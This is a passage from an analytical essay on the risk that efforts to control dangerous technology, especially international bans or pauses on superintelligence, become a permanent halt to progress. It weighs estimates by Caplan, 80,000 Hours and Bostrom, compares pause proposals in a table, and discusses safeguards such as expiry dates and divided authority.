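Caplan's estimate is 250 times higher if the world becomes one country than if the number of countries does not fall. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure of 5 percent would imply about a 20 percent chance of a world government. Technology changes his estimate less. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, the estimate would fall to 3 percent if parents were free to decide how to use the screening, and rise to 10 percent if governments regulated it extensively. In 2008 he wrote on the blog Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

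80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that they succeed. The last figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. An earlier version of the profile used 10, 3 and 1 percent, which came to about 1 in 30,000. The estimate is not much of a guide, since the revision raised it a hundredfold.

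David Althaus, who has written about malevolent leaders, disputed the earlier figure. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all of humanity's future, but he thought one was considerably more likely, with a chance of perhaps more than 1 percent, to permanently control a significant part of it. He doubted that other countries would reliably resist, since autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before and during the Second World War. Such a regime could be terrible without causing a crunch, because countries outside it could go on developing.

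Nobody in this group estimates the chance of a permanent halt to technology. Caplan's 5 percent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on that chance, because it would include a totalitarian world government that kept innovating and exclude a contented world that gave up technology. It also covers regimes that last a thousand years, which is far short of permanent. If the yearly risk of ending were constant, a regime or society with even odds of lasting 1,000 years would have only about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting 10,000.

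## International control of AI and the risk of a permanent halt

The rulers in Bostrom's sketch stop progress because they object to it, and Caplan adds that rulers might do so just to stay in power. A government could also stop a technology to protect people from it. Bostrom has argued for some of the powers such a government would need.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom lists advanced surveillance among the technologies that could make a misguided world government permanent. But he also recommends pursuing it "as vigorously as possible", along with information technology and ways of making people more intelligent, because surveillance would help states enforce rules on dangerous inventions. He admits in a note that dictators could use it too, and hopes for what the writer David Brin calls two-way transparency, in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them.

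Bostrom also wants countries to act together. His example is a form of nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere. National laws would achieve little if a few countries went ahead with it anyway. If persuasion failed, he thinks a coalition should be ready to use force against countries that refused to regulate it. But the regulation he proposes would limit the technology's use only until defences were ready.

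### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and somebody would have used such a bomb.

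Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it.

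Preventive policing would deal with the individuals. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI flags suspicious behaviour to human officers. Global governance would deal with states, for example if a new weapon gave a great advantage to whoever struck first. He mentions AI as one technology that might create an incentive to strike first.

Bostrom also considers and rejects giving up technological development in general. People almost everywhere would have to stop inventing things, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. The world government here would use surveillance to let progress continue safely, rather than to stop it as in the 2002 crunch.

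Bostrom acknowledges that the same apparatus could serve either purpose. If a pernicious ideology or an interest group captured a world government, he writes, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He made the point more strongly in 2013, in a note to an early version of the urn argument (*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, note 28). He warned that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone continually, or to censor hazardous information indefinitely, would create "very significant existential risks" of its own unless it had adequate safeguards. His examples were permanent stagnation and a flawed future under a repressive totalitarian regime.

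Whether global control would reduce existential risk depends partly on what "devastation" means. Bostrom defines it as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. If, for illustration, devastation has a 50 percent chance without global control, and one devastation in ten would end in extinction or permanent collapse, the existential risk from devastation is 5 percent. A world government that prevented every devastation would still raise existential risk if it had more than a 5 percent chance of ending in permanent tyranny or stagnation. Someone who cared mainly about the billion or more people who might die in a devastation could reasonably want the world government anyway.

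*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk even if Bostrom's hypothesis were true. A commenter objected that the essay attributes positions to Bostrom that he "merely analyzes". Someone else suggested that very good vaccines or protective equipment could handle a biological black ball without mass surveillance, and the first commenter agreed that there are many possible solutions.

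The commenter is right that Bostrom's argument is conditional. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false, and he offers no overall verdict on surveillance or global governance. However, he does say the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen both, which other considerations might outweigh. He also gives a reason to start early, since a black ball might leave only hours or days to respond and a surveillance system would take years to build.

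### Fear as a route to world government

In a passage from his 2008 chapter, quoted on Econlib, Caplan suggests how an order opposed to progress might come to rule the whole world: "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government", which then turns totalitarian. Huxley's controllers came to power in much the same way. Caplan writes that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that unification may be the greater threat.

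Caplan's evidence is that governments have often done more harm by attacking a problem than the problem itself did. Countries that waged "total war" on poverty often stifled growth and starved, while many that did nothing grew rich. This is a good argument against drastic action when fears are exaggerated, but it is less helpful when they are justified, because a country that does nothing about poverty can change its policy later, and nobody can after extinction.

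Fear has also done little to unite countries so far. Bostrom observes that although both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A more frightening danger might do more, especially after an accident that killed many people.

### Never building superintelligence

By 2023, Bostrom had begun to worry about a permanent halt to AI in particular. In an interview with UnHerd, he said it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI, because he thinks all the paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. On that view, a permanent ban on AI would keep humanity from reaching most of its potential, even if every other technology kept improving.

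Bostrom feared that AI might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, leading to a "permafrost" in which nobody ever built it. He still called this unlikely, but thought it more likely than he had a year earlier, and he wanted people to be slightly more concerned about AI than they were. This scenario is closer to his static social equilibrium than to his world government, because public opinion would prevent AI from being built without the need for police.

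Bostrom also told UnHerd that waiting has its own dangers. If synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology arrive before superintelligence, humanity has to survive three dangerous transitions in a row. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could help with the other two. For example, if each transition had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be 27 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. But this comparison holds only if AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and Bostrom acknowledges that people need time to prepare for it.

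Some of the people most afraid of AI agree with Bostrom that never building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a catastrophe. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has said that the institute's leaders hold this view. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, so they would accept a much greater risk of permanent stagnation than Bostrom would.

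### The case for a short pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence. He takes a person-affecting view, here meaning that he counts only the interests of existing people. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day.

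In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, then launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold drops to 33 percent.

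Those thresholds assume that the only choices are now and never. When waiting is possible, the best delay in the model balances the deaths during that time against the improvement in safety. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and about nine years when it starts at 50 percent. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a working AGI, because they can then study the real system. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

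Under the same models, a permanent halt is sometimes the best choice. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom gives results for people who discount the future by 3 percent a year. If the risk is 50 percent and safety research makes no progress, they should never launch. If the risk is 95 percent and falls by a thousandth each year, they should wait 784 years, by which time everyone whose interests the model includes would presumably be dead.

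In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes the paper for leaving out future people, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also thinks most people would refuse anything like a 95 percent risk of death in exchange for a very long life. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient because Bostrom chose which question to study and publish first.

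The harm done by a long pause depends greatly on whether one counts future people. A 200-year pause is hardly better than a permanent one for people alive today. But if future generations matter equally, even a very long pause does little harm if it ends, so the main concern is the chance that it becomes permanent.

That chance can be set against the gain in safety. Suppose that launching now has a probability x of causing extinction, that a pause would reduce this to y, and that the pause has a probability s of becoming permanent. If a permanent halt is as bad as extinction, and nothing else goes wrong in the meantime, the pause is worthwhile when

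(1 − s) × (1 − y) > 1 − x

If a permanent halt were as bad as extinction, a pause that cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent would justify up to an 11 percent chance of a permanent halt, while a cut from 2 to 1 percent would justify only about a 1 percent chance. Anyone who thinks a static world would be much better than extinction can accept higher chances.

### How a pause could become permanent

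Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many ways a pause could backfire. Governments might build a strong control apparatus to enforce it, which would make the world more totalitarian. A brief moratorium might also become what he calls a "de facto permaban", possibly without anyone formally deciding to make it permanent.

Bostrom illustrates how a halt could become permanent with a person who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Whenever the date for launching superintelligence arrives, people may think "not today" and set a new one. The delays could continue even if nobody were inconsistent. The people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few decades, and by the time they grew old, others like them would have taken over.

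Bostrom expects competition to prevent a permanent halt in most cases. If a leading company paused, the pause would end when its rivals caught up. A national moratorium could last longer. The danger is greatest under a tightly enforced international ban run by a body with broad discretion over timing. These features would make the ban effective, but also more likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere and the body could keep delaying the restart.

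Some supporters of a pause reply that a realistic one would have no fixed length and would end when the world reached a consensus that AI was safe or that the remaining risk was worth taking. They add that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having created a global tyranny. That precedent is reassuring about tyranny but less so about permanence, since nobody expects those controls to end. A consensus may also never come. If every major government has to agree before development resumes, any one of them can keep the ban in place.

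In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne treat a ban on AI research as one of four ways humanity might survive. They see serious obstacles to a ban, because companies and countries have so much to gain from more powerful systems and people disagree about the danger. These obstacles are also a reason to doubt that the permanent halt Bostrom describes would happen, since a ban that never starts cannot become permanent. But a worldwide ban that overcame them would probably have strong enforcement and wide support, which would also make it harder to end.

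### What people have proposed

Recent proposals differ greatly in how much they would stop and for how long. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. In November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

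| Proposal | What it would stop | Enforcement | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of one company's next model | The company itself | After six weeks or more |
| AI Futures Project's plan | Superintelligence | Presumably governments | 2040 |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Left open | On broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
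| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms | Governments, worldwide | No fixed date |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing outright; it covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Agreement between nations | Human control would be permanent |

Anthropic's delay poses almost no risk of a permanent halt, because its competitors can keep developing AI. It may also do little for safety, since the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

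Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty carries the most risk of a permanent halt, because it has the widest scope and no expiry date. They do not want it to last forever, and Bostrom notes that they seem to favour eventually building superintelligence with the help of a team of genetically engineered geniuses. But a government that inherited the treaty would not have to share that goal.

The Manchester Compact would allow development to continue, but if its "always" were strictly enforced, later generations could not hand some decisions to machines even if they had good reasons to. The Compact is a statement of principle between governments, so it would be much easier to abandon than a system of inspections.

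### Safeguards and what they cost

A ban with an expiry date would lapse unless its members agreed to renew it, so those who wanted to continue the ban would have to make the case for it. But countries could prepare for the date by stockpiling chips and improving their algorithms, and capabilities might then jump suddenly and dangerously when the ban ended. Members can also remove the date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

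Stating criteria for resuming AI development would tie the end of a ban to evidence. The criteria have to be achievable, and "broad scientific consensus" may not be if a determined minority of scientists can always withhold it. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A vote could establish whether they do, but he concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition. Precise technical tests would be even clearer than a vote, but developers could train a system to pass them without making it safe. Good tests may also be hard to devise. In one of his models, Bostrom assumes that tests can usually detect a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

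Divided authority would make it harder for one group to take over the means of enforcement. In 2019, Bostrom suggested designing a surveillance system that works only when several independent parties give permission, and that shows officials only the information they need. However, a country that was cheating could refuse permission for a search of its own laboratories. If lifting the ban also required unanimous permission, any one party could keep it in place. To guard against a permanent halt, the ban would have to expire unless the parties agreed to renew it.

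Monitoring only large data centres and the supply of advanced chips would give a government far less power over its citizens than making them wear cameras around their necks. It would leave political meetings and most scientific research alone, so opponents of the ban could still organize against it. But Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep advancing during a pause, people may eventually be able to run dangerous systems on consumer-grade machines. Inspectors would then have to watch far more computers or give up. Yudkowsky and Soares would reduce this problem by also banning research into better algorithms, but enforcing that would mean watching researchers, as Mond does in *Brave New World*.
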